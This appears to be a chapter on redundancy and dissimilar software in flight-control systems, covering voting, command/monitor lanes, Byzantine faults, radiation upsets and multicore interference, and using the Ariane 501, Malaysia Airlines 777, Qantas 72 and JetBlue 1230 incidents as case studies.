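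For now, the best use of cheap AI-written versions in aviation seems to be checking the certified program. A manufacturer could have several models write the spoiler controller, compare their programs' outputs with the certified one's overnight, and ask an engineer to explain each difference. The extra programs would stay on the ground, so they would not have to meet the level A objectives, and a mistake in one of them would waste only the time spent investigating it. Even if every program agreed, the engineers would still have to run their own tests, because the models might all have misread the same requirement.

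## Running versions on different hardware and comparing their outputs

When two versions disagree in flight, the system has to respond within a fraction of a second, with little information beyond their outputs. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which outputs to compare, how large a difference matters and what the system should do when it finds one.

Designers also have to decide how much the computers should differ. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Three computers using that chip would have given the same wrong answer, but one with a different make of processor would have given a different answer. The table shows which problems a comparison in flight can reveal.

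| Problem | Three identical computers | Different processors and compilers, one source program | Different processors, separately written programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chip failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Processor design error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler defect | No | Usually | Usually |
| Bad batch of components | Only if the computers fail one at a time | Usually | Usually |
| Coding mistake | No | No | Often |
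| Wrong requirement | No | No | No |

Computers of any make would have kept the spoilers down at Warsaw, because the specification required it.

### Voting and mid-value selection

The simplest comparison checks whether outputs are exactly equal. This suits identical processors that run the same program in step. For example, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing integrated avionics takes another step forward* (2003), each module in the Boeing 777's information-management computer contains two microprocessors of the same type and compares their outputs on every clock cycle, so it can isolate a random failure before it spreads. This comparison would miss a design error in the chips, because both would make the same error on the same cycle.

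Different processors round numbers differently and read their sensors at slightly different times, so correct outputs seldom match exactly. Many systems therefore use mid-value selection, which takes the middle of three values. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) gives the example of a radio altimeter that reads 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200. If the other two altimeters read 198 and 203, the average is 300 feet, which is 100 feet too high, but the middle value is 203. As long as only one value is bad, the middle one lies within the range of the two good ones.

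This works without a limit on how far the values may differ, but designers still need one for declaring a unit failed, especially when only two remain. If the two remaining altimeters read 203 and 500, the 777's flight computers cannot determine which is right, so they discard both.

### Command/monitor pairs

Each Airbus flight-control computer contains two lanes instead of three, with separate processors, memory and power supplies. The command lane moves a control surface, and the monitor lane calculates where that surface should be and compares that position with the actual one. If the two lanes disagree for long enough, either one can disconnect the computer through relays, and another computer takes over.

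To keep a function after one failure, designers need two pairs of processors, or four in total, instead of three processors that vote. But each pair is simple and fails in a predictable way. On the A340-600, four paired computers can control pitch, and one is enough to fly the aircraft. Three would have met the safety objectives, but the fourth lets airlines take off with one out of order.

Comparing the outputs of two computing lanes does not catch an error when both apply the same flawed rule to the same false data, as happened on a Qantas A330 in 2008.

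### Choosing the threshold and the delay

A pair disconnects when its outputs differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001, *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*). Raising either limit reduces false disconnections but lets more errors go undetected.

Suppose two lanes compare elevator angles every 40 milliseconds, which is within the range of 10 to 100 milliseconds that Lala and Harper give for the interval between control inputs in safety-critical systems. Small differences in sensors and timing make the healthy results differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. If the threshold is 0.6 degrees, healthy lanes will exceed it in 0.27 per cent of comparisons. At 90,000 comparisons an hour, this produces 243 false alarms an hour.

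Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several large differences in a row. But if the command lane has really failed and is driving the elevator at 30 degrees per second, the elevator moves another 1.2 degrees with each extra comparison.

| Large differences needed in a row | Average time between false disconnections | Furthest a runaway elevator moves past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
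| 1 | 15 seconds | 1.2° |
| 2 | 1.5 hours | 2.4° |
| 3 | 565 hours | 3.6° |
| 4 | 209,000 hours | 4.8° |

These times assume that successive comparisons are statistically independent. In turbulence, one large difference makes another more likely, so a real system would disconnect more often. If the designers instead doubled the threshold to 1.2 degrees and acted on a single comparison, the system would respond quickly to a runaway and disconnect falsely about once every 5,600 hours. But it would take about three minutes on average to detect a steady half-degree error, compared with about two seconds if it waited for three differences above 0.6 degrees. The designers would have to show that the aircraft can tolerate such an error for that long. Briere and colleagues say that Airbus assesses undetectable errors for their effect on handling and structural loads.

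The settings also depend on how well the designers know the aircraft. On several early test flights of the 777, the flight computers shut down all rudder control because the rudder seemed to have moved about 2 degrees further than commanded. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that the programmers had not anticipated how much the tail would flex when the rudder moved. No equipment had failed, but the permitted range was too narrow, so the engineers widened it.

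### Boeing 777: three channels with three lanes each

The 777 entered service in June 1995. Each of its three identical primary flight computers is a complete channel that calculates commands for the control surfaces. Four mainly analogue units, called actuator control electronics, send signals from the pilots' controls to the channels and move the surfaces according to the resulting commands.

Each channel has three lanes, which Flight International described as independent and different sets of microprocessors with separate power supplies and data-bus interfaces. According to lecture slides from a German university, HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2011), the processors are the Intel 80486, Motorola 68040 and AMD 29050, and different Ada compilers produced the programs. Bartley, who worked at Boeing, calls all nine lanes "identical", but he most likely meant their function, because all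 nine calculate the same control laws.

The system compares outputs at two levels. Within a channel, one lane transmits the results while the other two check them, and any two lanes can shut down the third. The three channels then exchange their commands, and each selects the middle value for every actuator, so all three should send the same command.

Suppose the AMD chip has a design error that affects one calculation. The AMD lane in every channel produces the same wrong result, but the Intel and Motorola lanes in that channel outvote it. The aircraft loses three of its nine lanes, and all three channels keep working. If the designers had instead given each channel its own type of processor, the same error would have disabled a whole channel.

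A channel that loses one lane continues on the other two, and it shuts down if it loses a second. Airlines may operate the aircraft indefinitely with one failed lane, for ten days with two failed lanes in different channels, and for one day with a whole channel out of service.

A mistake in the Ada source code would affect all nine lanes. Norris (1995), in *Boeing's Seventh Wonder*, puts the program at about 132,000 lines. Because the lanes would agree, the pilots would have to notice that the computers were wrong. They could then switch off all three channels and send their commands directly through the actuator control electronics. As a last resort, a mechanical link moves the horizontal stabiliser and two spoilers.

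Redundancy also made the system harder for Boeing to get working. The aircraft needs only one channel to fly, but the Seattle Times reported that at one stage running all three together crashed the data bus that connected them. In the spring of 1994, a few weeks before the first flight, the supplier still could not keep all three running for long.

### Why Boeing dropped separately written software

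Boeing originally planned to use three different programs and, according to the Seattle Times, assigned three separate teams at the supplier, GEC-Avionics, to write them. The teams asked for so many clarifications of Boeing's specification that work fell behind, and Boeing chose to have one team write a single program for all the computers.

Ward (1996), in the internet discussion *Ada / Boeing 777*, recalled a magazine article that gave a different reason. It said that work on the other two programs, in C and PL/M, had stopped after 18 months, and that their programmers had become testers on the Ada version because the experts needed to work together. Ward did not believe this explanation. In the same discussion, Garlington (1996), an engineer at Lockheed, recalled a conference account of one source program, three compilers and three types of processor.

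The exact reasons are uncertain, because Boeing declined to be interviewed by the Seattle Times and the other accounts are recollections. But the accounts agree on what happened, and the reasons they give are compatible. When a specification is unclear, the teams ask questions, and each answer pushes all of them towards the same interpretation. The programs become more similar but still cost three times as much to write and verify.

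Boeing's engineers had considered the danger of shared mistakes. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) lists generic errors, common-mode faults and dissimilarity among the issues the architecture had to address. In a patent application filed in 2003, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, Yeh proposed channels with two lanes, using different processors and compilers, and called the arrangement "fail-passive to generic errors". This means that the lanes would disagree and stop safely. That holds for errors in the processors and compilers, but not for a mistake in source code that both lanes share.

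Moving two teams from writing to testing was probably a reasonable use of skilled people, given how often separately written programs failed together in the experiments. But with only one program, comparing the 777's lanes can't reveal a coding mistake, so the aircraft depends more on verifying that program.

### Airbus: two kinds of computer and four programs

The A320, which entered service in 1988, has five computers for pitch and roll. Two control the elevators and ailerons and use Motorola 68010 processors. The other three control the spoilers and elevators and use Intel 80186 processors. Different companies designed and built the two kinds. Each kind has one program for its command lane and another for its monitor lane, making four programs in all. Briere and colleagues note that one program could have done the job.

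Using different programs in the two lanes of a computer makes it less likely that both lanes will send a control surface the wrong way. Differences between the two kinds of computer make it less likely that one mistake will shut down all five computers.

The two kinds of computer also have different functional specifications. The elevator and aileron computers run elaborate control laws that keep the aircraft within safe limits, while the spoiler and elevator computers run simpler ones. Some mistakes in the requirements for the elaborate laws therefore do not appear in the simpler computers. This gives Airbus some protection that three teams working from one specification could not provide.

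Airbus kept the arrangement on later aircraft. On the A340, a tool generated part of the primary computers' code from the specification, using different translators for the command and monitor lanes. Programmers wrote the secondary computers' code by hand. On the A380, the primary computers use PowerPC processors and the secondary computers use Sharc processors.

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a 2006 conference paper by Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes the command and monitor lanes inside one computer as having basically the same hardware. A processor error could therefore affect both lanes, though perhaps in different ways because they run different programs. The 777 has the opposite arrangement, in which each channel runs the same source program on different processors.

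Two incidents in service persuaded the engineers that different hardware was worthwhile. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the computers overheated. Both elevator-aileron computers shut down because they came from a batch containing a component that could not tolerate the full specified temperature range. On one A340 flight, an unusual failure of a single component disabled all three primary computers until a reset restored them. In both cases, the other kind of computer was still available.

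By then the fly-by-wire Airbuses had flown more than 40 million hours with only two such cases, but either could have been very serious if all the computers had been alike. Both were hardware problems, so they are not evidence that the separately written software has prevented a failure.

Keeping the hardware different has become harder as the number of chip suppliers has fallen. Two design teams choosing independently may now pick the same component, so Airbus has its teams agree to choose different ones. An earlier talk, *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (2004), describes this as a move from "random" to managed dissimilarity. Agreeing requires the teams to communicate, which the usual rules of N-version programming would forbid.

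Airbus also provides a last backup so that the aircraft can keep flying while the crew restarts the computers. It is mechanical on the A320 and electrical on the A380. The company does not count this backup when it calculates whether the system is safe enough to certify.

### Space Shuttle: four alike and one backup

The Space Shuttle carried five identical IBM computers. During launch and re-entry, four of them ran the same program and the fifth ran a separately developed backup.

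The Space Shuttle's four computers had to stay in step, so programmers placed synchronisation points throughout the software. At each point, a computer stopped, signalled that it was ready and waited for the others. If one did not respond within a set time, the rest treated it as failed and continued. Each computer also received the sensor data that the others requested, so all four used the same data. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* describes how the set detected a failed computer and identified it to the crew. At the main control surfaces, the hydraulic actuators combined four commands, so three correct commands could overpower a faulty one.

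These comparisons could not reveal a mistake in the program that all four computers shared. The backup was there in case of such a mistake, and its developers kept it simple. It covered only launch, re-entry and limited control in orbit, generally in the most basic mode. It followed the flight continuously but took control only if an astronaut pressed a button on the hand controller. Because switching was manual, a false alarm could not by itself transfer control to the backup, but the crew had to recognise when the four computers agreed on a wrong output.

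All five computers had the same processor, so a design error in it could have disabled the backup too.

No crew had to engage the backup in an emergency in 135 missions. It did delay the first launch by two days in April 1981, when it could not synchronise with the other four computers. Engineers found a timing mistake in the main program that earlier tests had missed. The mistake had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the computers started.

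| | Boeing 777 | Airbus A320 | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Three alike, with three lanes each | Five of two kinds, with two lanes each | Five alike |
| Processors | Three types in every computer | One type for each kind of computer | One type |
| Software | One source program | Four programs | One program in four computers, another in the fifth |
| Response to a wrong output | The other lanes outvote it | The pair disconnects and another takes over | The other computers outvote it, or the crew engages the backup |
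| What could still affect every computer | A mistake in the source program or its requirements | A mistake in requirements that both kinds share | A processor design error or a shared requirement |

### When one unit sends different values to different computers

Voting works only if the non-faulty computers use the same values. Suppose three computers, A, B and C, share their readings and then decide by majority whether the aircraft has landed. The wheels are just touching the runway, so A's sensor detects a landing and B's does not. C is faulty and sends "landed" to A but "in the air" to B. A therefore finds a majority for "landed", while B finds a majority for "in the air".

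| Computer | A's reading | B's reading | C's reading as received | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Landed | In the air | Landed | Landed |
| B | Landed | In the air | In the air | In the air |

A and B are both working correctly and follow the same rule, but they produce opposite outputs. If A controls the left spoilers and B the right, only the left spoilers will rise. If the system compares A with B, it may disconnect both and leave C in control.

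A fault is called Byzantine when different receivers get different values from the same source. An ordinary electrical fault can cause this, without any deliberate deception. Suppose a worn part sends a signal of 1.5 volts, about halfway between the voltages for 0 and 1. A receiver that switches at 1.4 volts reads it as 1, and one that switches at 1.6 volts reads it as 0, though both receivers meet their specifications.

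Researchers at SRI International studied the problem in the 1970s while designing a computer for NASA, which was considering fuel-saving airliners with too little natural stability to fly safely without computers. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (1978) describes the computer they designed.

The solution is a fourth computer, D, and a second round of messages. Suppose C sends "landed" to A and D, and "in the air" to B. A, B and D then send each other what they received. All three now have two reports of "landed" and one of "in the air", so they all record C's reading as "landed", even though that may be wrong. They do the same for every other reading and then vote on identical lists.

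Three computers are too few to tolerate one faulty one. If A receives "landed" from C, but B reports to A that C sent "in the air", A cannot determine whether C sent two different values or B passed on the wrong one. In general, tolerating f faulty units takes 3f + 1 units and f + 1 rounds of messages, but fewer units are enough if each message carries a signature that no other unit can forge.

Healthy computers can disagree if they receive different data. In May 2008, while technicians were fuelling a Shuttle for launch, one of its four main computers disagreed with the other three, and a second dropped out a few seconds later. During troubleshooting, the remaining two disagreed as well. All four computers were healthy, but a faulty diode in a unit that supplied them with data had caused them to receive different values.

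A 2003 paper by Kevin Driscoll and colleagues describes a series of Byzantine faults on a large fly-by-wire airliner, according to a summary by RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University. The authorities came close to grounding the type. Driscoll has also explained how Boeing designed the 777's flight controls to avoid such faults, according to a post in the System Safety mailing list thread *A real-world Byzantine failure*.

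Using different processors does not protect against Byzantine faults, and may make them slightly more likely if the processors' input circuits switch at different voltages. Designers have to make sure that all working computers have the same input data before they start calculating.

### Bits flipped by radiation

Cosmic rays produce high-energy particles that can flip a bit in a chip without damaging the chip, which engineers call a single-event upset. Suppose the spoiler controller stores its 72-knot limit as the binary number 01001000. If a particle flips the second bit from the left, the number becomes 00001000, which is 8. The controller would then treat a wheel speed of 9 knots as a sign of landing, even though its program is correct.

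Spacecraft often use radiation-hardened chips, but these are too large, heavy and slow for airliners and use too much power. Airliners typically use error-correcting memory, but this does not protect the registers and caches inside the processor. The main defence is to compare the outputs of several computers, which can be identical because a radiation particle will normally affect only one of them.

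Programmers can add a second defence. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the one used in the A380's landing-gear software in the early 2000s. Several computers controlled the landing gear, but EASA also required protection in the software itself. Daniels and colleagues first worked out which data could cause harm if they changed. They then kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted:

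| | Stored bits | Value | After an upset in copy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 01001000 | 72 | 00001000, or 8 |
| Copy 2 | 01001000 | 72 | 72 |
| Copy 3, inverted | 10110111 | 72 | 72 |

The program compared the copies, restored the damaged one from the others and added one to a permanent count of corruptions.

The inverted copy helps with a different kind of error, in which a fault fills the whole area of memory with zeros. Three ordinary copies would all read 0 and appear correct, but an inverted copy would read 255, which would show that something was wrong. A simple majority vote would still choose 0, so the program would have to treat this pattern as a failure instead of restoring the inverted copy from the other two.

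DO-248C, a companion to DO-178C, suggests other precautions, such as repeating a calculation, checking stored data against a checksum, or using a watchdog timer that resets the computer if the program stops responding. Programmers can also avoid tests for exact equality. If an upset changed a loop's counter from 8 to 24, a loop that stops when the counter equals 10 could run far too long, while one that stops at "10 or more" would end at once.

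Daniels suspects that upsets are fairly common at cruising altitude and that most systems handle them without anyone noticing. Counts like the one in the A380 software would show whether this is true, but Daniels gives no figures from it. Software changes can weaken the protection. After an A320 upset in October 2025, Airbus found that a new software release had made a flight-control computer susceptible to upsets.

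### Several cores on one chip

A multicore processor has several processing units, or cores, on one chip. Each core can run its own program, but the cores usually share memory, data buses and some cache. A program on one core can therefore slow down a program on another, even if they never exchange data.

Suppose a flight-control calculation has to finish within 10 milliseconds. It takes 6 milliseconds when the processor's other cores are idle, including 2 milliseconds for 20,000 memory accesses at 100 nanoseconds each. If three other cores use the same memory heavily, each access may have to wait for one access from each of them. The calculation's memory accesses then take 8 milliseconds instead of 2, so it takes 12 milliseconds in total and misses its deadline. All its results are still correct, and tests run with the other cores idle would not reveal the missed deadline.

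EASA published guidance on multicore processors, AMC 20-193, in January 2022, and the FAA published the equivalent AC 20-193 in January 2024. The guidance applies when more than one core is active and software or hardware at levels A to C is involved. The manufacturer has to find the ways programs on different cores can interfere with each other, called interference channels, and show that its protection against each one works. It also has to show that the programs together never need more memory, bus time or other shared resources than the chip can provide.

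Engineers then have to test each program's timing with the others running. They may test programs separately if they first show that the system keeps the programs apart in memory and time, for example by giving each core a fixed quota of memory accesses. They must also protect the chip's configuration against accidental changes and provide a way to detect and contain failures inside the chip, possibly with a monitor outside it.

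Finding every interference channel is difficult because chip makers do not publish all the details of their designs. Engineers can run programs that overload the shared parts and measure the delay, but the worst delay they observe may not be the worst possible.

Putting the command and monitor lanes on two cores of one chip would save space, but the lanes would share a clock, a power supply and any design error in the chip. Separate chips avoid the shared clock and power supply, but the cores within each chip may still interfere with one another. If every channel uses the same multicore processor and runs the same programs on the same schedule, this interference could make all of them miss a deadline at the same moment. A watchdog timer would detect the delay and hand control to another computer, but that would help only if the other computer was not late too.

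## In-service failures that several defences missed

Official investigations of four events describe in detail how a defect got past several defences. One event destroyed a rocket, and the other three were sudden, uncommanded movements of airliners. Nobody died in any of them. By May 2026, investigators had established the technical causes of three but were still working on the most recent, a JetBlue flight in October 2025. Because the defences failed in all four cases, these events can't show how often the same defences succeed.

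### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, an uncrewed rocket, took off from Kourou, French Guiana, swerved about 30 seconds later, broke up and exploded. The project used many of the same defences as airliner projects, including reviews, tests at several levels and redundant equipment, although airliner certification rules do not apply to rockets.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault lay in the software of the inertial reference systems, the units that measured the rocket's position and movement. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One supplied the main computer with data while the other ran alongside as a spare. The failure went as follows:

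1. Both units calculated a value related to horizontal velocity as a 64-bit number, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.
2. About 37 seconds after the command to start the main engine, the value grew too large. The spare unit detected the error and shut itself down, as its specification required.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same.
4. The active unit's last output was a diagnostic pattern. The main computer read it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
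5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow. The forces tore it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The calculation was useless by then, because it belonged to a routine that aligns the unit before launch. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets. Keeping it running let controllers restart an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in the last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets could use the same software.

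The routine had worked on Ariane 4 because that rocket could not gain enough horizontal speed to trigger the defect while the routine was running. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so it triggered the defect.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might not fit their formats. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody checked that reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory.

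### Why reviews, tests and a spare did not save Ariane 5

The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so a tester working from the specification had no reason to simulate it. Traceability would not have exposed the unnecessary routine either, because the code traced to an obsolete requirement. Coverage measurement would also have missed the fault, because the faulty conversion ran in every alignment and failed only when the number was too large.

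Engineers could have found the defect on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals. They planned to include the real units in simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They argued that the units would already have passed their own tests, that the test signals would not be precise enough, and that only a model could simulate some failures. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found these arguments technically valid but concluded that the project had taken a definite risk. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure by running the real software with the recorded trajectory.

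All the main partners and some outside experts took part in the reviews, which dealt with thousands of other problems. But the source code contained no justification for leaving three variables unprotected, and the justification was hard to find among the project's many documents. A reviewer could confirm that the partners had approved the decision without learning the assumptions about the trajectory behind it.

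The spare unit could not help because it ran the same program on nearly the same data. The designers had assumed that an error would come from a random hardware fault, so the rule was to shut down the faulty unit and switch to the other. In this case, the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. Replacing the oversized value with 32,767 would have been harmless, because nothing needed the result after lift-off.

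A separately written version might have avoided the failure, because another team could have chosen a different number format or protected different variables. But a second version would have been expensive, and its team would have worked from the same incomplete specification.

The board recommended switching off the alignment routine at lift-off, including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and using as much real equipment as possible in simulations. It wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimate after an error. It also asked for outside reviewers to examine the substance of arguments instead of confirming that someone had checked them.

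### Malaysia Airlines 777, 2005

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through about 36,500 feet on autopilot when its nose suddenly rose to about 18 degrees. The aircraft climbed to over 41,000 feet while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots saw simultaneous warnings that they were flying too fast and too slowly. They disconnected the autopilot, regained control and returned to Perth.

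The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traced the upset to the air data inertial reference unit, which supplies the flight computers with data on airspeed, altitude and movement. The unit contained six accelerometers so that it could keep working after one failed.

| When | What happened | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | Accelerometer 5 failed and began giving high readings | Stopped using it |
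| Each later power-up | Accelerometer 5 was still faulty | Did not check the stored record of the failure |
| August 2005 | Accelerometer 6 failed | Stopped using accelerometer 6 and started using accelerometer 5 again |

The unit then reported a vertical acceleration of −2.3 g, although the aircraft had been climbing steadily, and did not mark the value as invalid. The defect affected only the data for flight control. Position and groundspeed from the same unit stayed correct, so it must still have had good acceleration data.

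Accelerometer 5 had failed in an unusual way, since most failed accelerometers read zero. The manufacturer found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, but none had produced dangerous outputs.

### How the 777's defect stayed hidden

The defect was in every version of the unit's software, but in version 03 other functions suppressed its effect. Version 04, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make the unit easier to repair, and this exposed the defect again. It remained in versions 05 to 07. A reviewer comparing versions 03 and 04 might have found nothing wrong with the changed lines, because the mistake was in code that had not changed.

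The makers had developed the software under DO-178A, the edition then in force, and had taken account of changes planned for DO-178B. They tested its functions, but no test combined a failure to a high value, a power cycle and a second large failure. The requirements did not include that sequence.

Covering such sequences would not have taken many tests. If each accelerometer can fail to zero, to a high value or to a low value, there are nine combinations of failure types for each of the 30 ordered pairs of accelerometers. Testing each combination with and without a restart between the two failures makes 540 cases, which a simulator could run automatically. However, somebody would first have to think that restarting the unit might matter.

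Redundancy also gave the airline less reason to replace the unit. The first failure produced a maintenance message but no alert to the pilots, and Boeing treated the timing of a replacement as an economic decision for operators. By the day of the upset, one of the unit's four processors and one of its six gyroscopes had also failed. Johnson and Holloway warn in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that hiding failures in this way can erode a system's protection without anyone noticing. Boeing provided a checklist for unreliable airspeed on its other aircraft types, but these pilots had none because the design was supposed to make that situation impossible.

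One defence did limit the effect of the false values. The flight computers compared the unit's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and used mid-value selection. During development, Boeing had concluded from its analysis that the main unit could not produce such outputs and that the comparison was unnecessary. Boeing kept it anyway, and the ATSB found that it prevented a more severe upset.

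Four weeks after the flight, the FAA ordered all 777 operators to return to version 03. In November 2005 Boeing offered version 08, which removed the defect itself. The manufacturer tested this version by making several internal parts fail and then turning the power off and on. Boeing also told airlines they could no longer fly with the backup unit out of service, and later added the missing checklist.

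### Qantas flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending short bursts of false data, or spikes. Two minutes later the nose pitched down to 8.4 degrees, throwing many people against the ceiling, and for about two seconds the captain's control input had no effect. A smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been seated without their seat belts fastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

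The ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) explains how three flight-control computers accepted false data from one of three sources. The computers used the middle of the three values for most measurements, but not for angle of attack, because two of the angle-of-attack sensors were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong even though the left sensor was correct.

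The computers therefore used the average of values 1 and 2, one from each side. If either differed too much from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If a value stayed wrong for more than one second, they stopped using its source for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next pair of values without comparing them with the third.

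This simplified example uses the angles from Airbus's simulation of the first pitch-down:

| Time | Value 1 | Values 2 and 3 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike begins | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| First spike ends, within one second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began, during a second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |

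An angle of attack of 26 degrees would mean the wing was stalled or close to it, so two protective functions moved the elevators a total of 10 degrees to push the nose down. If the computers had used the middle value, the angle they worked from would have stayed at 2.3 degrees.

### A late change that passed the safety assessment

The original A330 and A340 design did not include the 1.2-second rule and used the same method as the A320. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on the right side gave wrong values, and the system rejected the correct value from the left sensor. Airbus redesigned the filter to prevent this, but the redesign introduced the new defect.

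Airbus reviewed, simulated and tested the change. In the safety assessment, its analysts recognised that a false high angle could cause a pitch-down that the pilots could not counteract. But they found that this could happen only if two units gave false data together, which they calculated would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They considered a single spike and a steadily drifting value from one unit, and concluded that the filter could handle any failure of a single unit.

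The analysts had little reason to expect repeated spikes, because the unit manufacturer's analysis had not identified that kind of failure and Airbus had not seen it in service. The ATSB thought a systematic check of the filter, using all types of input in each mode and especially during changes between modes, could probably have found the defect.

The sensor unit's self-tests did not detect the false air data, so the unit sent it to other systems as valid. Investigators concluded that the unit had probably labelled one measurement as another, such as an altitude as an angle. They could not find what triggered the error. They considered a particle strike possible but had too little evidence to decide.

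Different teams had written the programs for the command and monitor lanes in each flight-control computer, but both had followed the same specification. Both lanes therefore accepted the second spike. Because they sampled the data at slightly different times, they disagreed briefly, and the first computer lost control of the elevators about two seconds after the pitch-down began. A second computer took over and later made the same error. After the second pitch-down, the system switched to a simpler set of control laws, which removed one of the two functions that had pushed the nose down.

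The same unit, on the same aircraft, had already sent spikes in September 2006, for about 30 minutes until the crew switched part of it off. The aircraft's path did not change, and the unit passed its tests on the ground, so it stayed in service. The investigators considered this reasonable given what the airline knew. They also found that airlines generally did not keep a full fault history for each unit, which could make recurring problems hard to spot.

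The upset was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is below the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure condition, and the investigators judged that the design had met the certification requirement. But the true rate is hard to estimate from a single event, and could be as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ at 95 per cent confidence. Airbus had set itself a stricter target of 10⁻⁹. If the aircraft had met it, the chance of even one such event in 28 million hours would have been less than 3 per cent.

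Airbus first told crews how to switch off a unit that behaved this way. When another Qantas A330 had the same problem in December 2008, its crew did so within 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then redesigned the filter, and the unit's manufacturer agreed to improve the self-tests.

### JetBlue flight 1230, 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the NTSB's record, as copied by NTSB Reports, an independent website.

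In a short preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, France's accident investigators, the BEA, report that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. They say it "likely" happened as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer to the other.

On 28 November Airbus told airlines to replace a recent software standard, L104, on these computers with the previous one, L103+. EASA and the FAA made the change mandatory the same day. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only the older software, but some needed a replacement computer.

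The cause remains uncertain despite the quick response. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. The NTSB recorded only that Airbus's preliminary assessment had identified the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor. Neither statement establishes that a particle struck this aircraft's computer. Direct proof may be impossible because a single-event upset does not damage the chip.

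Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added functions that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked enough protection for critical data, such as storing three copies. Daniels presents this as a guess because Airbus had released no further information, but it would explain why a software update could make the same hardware more vulnerable. Daniels also thinks the short time between the release and the upset suggests that particle strikes are common.

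If Daniels is right, ordinary tests on working equipment could not have revealed the problem, because the program would have given correct results as long as no bit changed. Engineers would have had to flip bits deliberately while the program ran and check whether a control surface moved. Reviewers could also have asked which new values could move the elevator and what would detect an error in each.

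The BEA's notice does not establish what the change of computer contributed. One computer may have detected an error and handed over control after the nose had started to drop, in which case the redundancy worked but took several seconds. Alternatively, the handover itself may have caused part of the movement. Investigators sent the flight recorders and the elevator and aileron computers for examination, and sent other components to their manufacturers.

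Going back to L103+ was sensible even without a proven cause, because airlines already had experience with it. The FAA had made the same choice with the 777 in 2005. However, an older version can have its own defects, and going back to it removes any improvements in the new version.

### Warning signs for an assessor

| Event | Defect | Defences that missed it | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
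| Ariane 501 | A value too large for its number format, in a routine the rocket did not need | Reviews, unit tests, flight simulations, identical spare | Nothing that could save the rocket |
| Malaysia Airlines 777 | Software that did not check which sensors had already failed | Tests, repeated software updates, redundant sensors | Comparison with a separate backup unit; the pilots |
| Qantas 72 | A filter that accepted new values without comparing all three | Safety assessment, simulations, sensor self-tests, command and monitor lanes | The captain; a limit on how far the elevators could respond |
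| JetBlue 1230 | Suspected: new software vulnerable to flipped bits | Not yet established | The autopilot; possibly the other computer |

When code is reused on a new aircraft, an assessor can ask for the largest and smallest value each variable can take on that aircraft, and compare them with the values the old design assumed. The assessor can also ask which of the code's functions the new aircraft still needs. A long record of safe service is much weaker evidence of safety if the new aircraft flies faster, has different sensors or starts up in a different order.

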